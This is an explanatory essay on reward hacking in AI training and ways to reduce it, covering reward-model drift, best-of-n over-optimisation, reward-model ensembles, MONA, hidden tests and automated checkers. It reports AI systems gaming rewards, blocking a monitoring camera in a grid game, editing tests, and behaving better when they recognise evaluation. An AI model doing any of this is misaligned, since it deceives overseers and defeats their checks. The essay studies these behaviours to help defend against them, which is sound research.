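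Updating a reward model can do harm if the new labels contain the same flaw as the old reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) explains that a reward model refitted to a flawed reward would learn to reward the hack. Freezing the reward model can also fail. In one run of the paper's comparison with a frozen model, the system exploited the model's errors until the predicted reward was far higher than any real result could be, and the system's true performance collapsed.

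Human ratings have this flaw if the system has learned to persuade people instead of helping them. Wang and colleagues warn that a system and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. A bank is better off because a borrower who games the score still defaults, and the bank eventually finds out.

### Stopping before the score misleads

A loan officer who may submit each application only once has less chance to find a flattering set of figures. AI developers can also limit a system's search for high rewards in several ways, and a 2022 result suggested that they should. In their paper on scaling laws for over-optimisation, Leo Gao and others compared the proxy reward with a stand-in for the true reward. As optimisation continued, the proxy kept rising, while the stand-in rose and then fell.

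*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains when to expect this shape. It studies selection at the time of use. In *best-of-n*, a system writes n answers to a question and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Generating more answers raises the expected score, but also the chance that the top answer scored highest because of an error in the reward model.

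For example, suppose we rank all of a system's possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and an answer's true quality is u − u²⁰. Quality then rises with the score for most answers, but falls to zero at the top, where the reward model rewards tricks.

| Candidates (n) | Average rank of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
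| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Four candidates are better than one, but a hundred are much worse.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, a developer can therefore find the peak with a simple search. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

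HedgeTune can also tune two gentler forms of selection. The first picks one of the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores. The second generates a random number of candidates for each question. Its results closely match those of a system trained with a drift penalty, so a developer can try different penalty strengths without training a new system for each.

The main weakness is that true scores are scarce. Scoring a small sample may be feasible, but the peak found there may not hold for other kinds of question. Best-of-n also only chooses among answers the system already gives, while training can make a rare trick common.

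Limits during training have had mixed results. In the experiments described in the previous section, a heavy drift penalty suppressed hacking but also most of the learning, and lighter penalties had no visible effect. Early stopping would have helped in Wolf and colleagues' first round, because the true reward collapsed only after the model had drifted a lot. But they could see the collapse only because they had a stand-in for the true reward.

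Developers can also combine several reward models and trust only scores on which they agree. If each of three models wrongly gives high scores to 10 per cent of tricks, and their errors are independent, only 0.1 per cent of tricks get high scores from all three. But *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites a study which found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models often share the same mistakes. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were very small. With larger models, averaging or using the lowest score worked almost as well as their best method.

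### Rewarding each step without waiting for the result

The officers at the European bank edited applications because an edit could lead to a bonus later. They would have had no reason to make false edits if a supervisor had judged each edit on its merits and nobody had earned anything from the resulting loan. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies this idea to AI. Its inventors tested it on software test writing, loan applications and a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox.

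In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, even many steps later. With MONA, the agent looks only a short way ahead, in the simplest case one step. An overseer with more foresight scores each action by how good an idea it seems, and this approval is the agent's only reward.

In the grid game, a camera monitors the agent as it does a simple task. The agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but ordinary training still rewards it because it leads to the extra score. With MONA, the only possible reward for blocking the camera is the overseer's approval, which an overseer who foresees the trick won't give.

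Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined this game using the original study's published data.

| Training method | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original data, so they confirm the study's reported results but don't repeat its training at full scale. The overseer in the second row could calculate exactly how good each action was, which is possible on a four-by-four board but not in most real work. For the third row, Heath replaced this overseer with two learned predictors, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, and used the difference between them as approval.

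With the learned overseer, the agent did not hack, but it also rarely did its task. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that has learned very little may not have learned to hack yet, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

MONA can't prevent a hack that earns approval in a single step, such as a persuasive false claim. The agent also misses good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, the agent again has a reason to work towards whatever outcome looks good, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

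### Hidden and varied tests

In the Kenya experiment, people who didn't know the scoring rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. A developer can similarly write two sets of tests for a coding task, use one as the reward and keep the other for measurement. If a program passes the first set and fails the second, the system has probably fitted its work to the first set.

A second set of tests works only if it never affects the reward. A system can learn to satisfy a test without seeing it, because training reinforces whatever passes. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards also worked out a lender's hidden rule by trial and error, with far fewer attempts.

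Hidden tests also become less reliable if developers use them to choose between systems. If 20 versions of a system can each solve half of all tasks, and the developer runs them on 100 hidden tasks, the best version's score will average about 59 per cent, purely by luck. Secrecy also doesn't help if a system behaves better whenever it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to in one of the environments described earlier. The argument for hiding tests is sensible, but it relies more on the comparison with people than on direct experiments with AI.

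There is better evidence for varying the tests, as two results suggest that a single fixed test makes reward models look better than they are. reWordBench changes the questions and answers in RewardBench in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A reward model that measured quality alone would score just as well on the changed version, but Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 20 per cent for their own method and 22 per cent for its nearest rival. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models did little better than guessing on hard examples in another test, RM-Bench, that controlled for style.

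Rewording the same answers may not be enough to test a correction, because training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Given a length penalty, one system might cut repetition and another might cut warnings. The fixed set contains neither system's new answers, so a score based on it would be the same for both.

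They show that a tester can tell these outcomes apart by also examining the answers systems give after optimisation, with and without the correction. They recommend doing this with at least two starting models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Even then, a good result applies only to the features the tester measured.

Developers rarely check this much. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had worked without side effects. With five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another 12, researchers reported an improvement after optimisation but too little about side effects, and for the remaining 13 they didn't measure true quality after optimisation. That measurement matters because, in an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the reward model with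 the best RewardBench score produced the weakest system.

### Checking the answer itself

An employer who watches a candidate do the work doesn't have to rely on her list of skills. Similarly, developers can test an AI system's work directly when a program can check the result. For a maths problem, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a coding task, it runs the system's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

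Hong and colleagues compared a rule-based maths checker with a learned one on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct.

| | Rule-based checker | Learned checker (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 345 of 549 | 543 of 549 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 15 of 549 | 58 of 549 |

The rule-based checker seldom accepts a wrong solution, but it rejects more than a third of the correct ones, mostly because the answer is in an unexpected format. A system trained with this checker as its reward may therefore learn to follow the expected format as well as to solve the problem.

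Despite these mistakes, the rule-based checker was a much better reward than a learned model that scored higher on a fixed test. Hong and colleagues built a reward model that is given the known answer alongside the system's solution. It judged 89 per cent of test solutions correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the checker. But when they kept this model fixed during training and used it as the reward, the Qwen system's accuracy fell from 55 to 39 per cent, while the checker raised it to 57. A good reward has to be hard to fool when a system is being trained to maximise it, and average accuracy on ordinary solutions doesn't measure that.

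Checking only the final answer does not test how the system reached it. Wang and colleagues point out that a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward as a careful solution. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that guesses gets full reward a quarter of the time, and training reinforces the guess. Code tests have a similar gap. They cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and they usually don't check whether the program is secure or easy to maintain. They also give no protection if the agent can edit them.

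A *proof checker*, such as Lean, closes the first of these gaps for mathematics. It checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so invented reasoning doesn't pass unless the checker has a fault. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose somebody wants a theorem about all large even numbers but mistakenly writes a condition that no number can meet. Any conclusion then follows, and the checker accepts a correct proof of a useless statement. If a system writes both the statement and the proof, training might reward it for finding statements that are easy to prove, so a person still has to read the statement.

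Much of what people ask AI systems for, such as advice or summaries, has no checker of this kind. A developer can check parts of it, for instance whether each quotation in a summary appears in the source. This gives the system an incentive to focus on those parts, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described for teachers paid by test scores.
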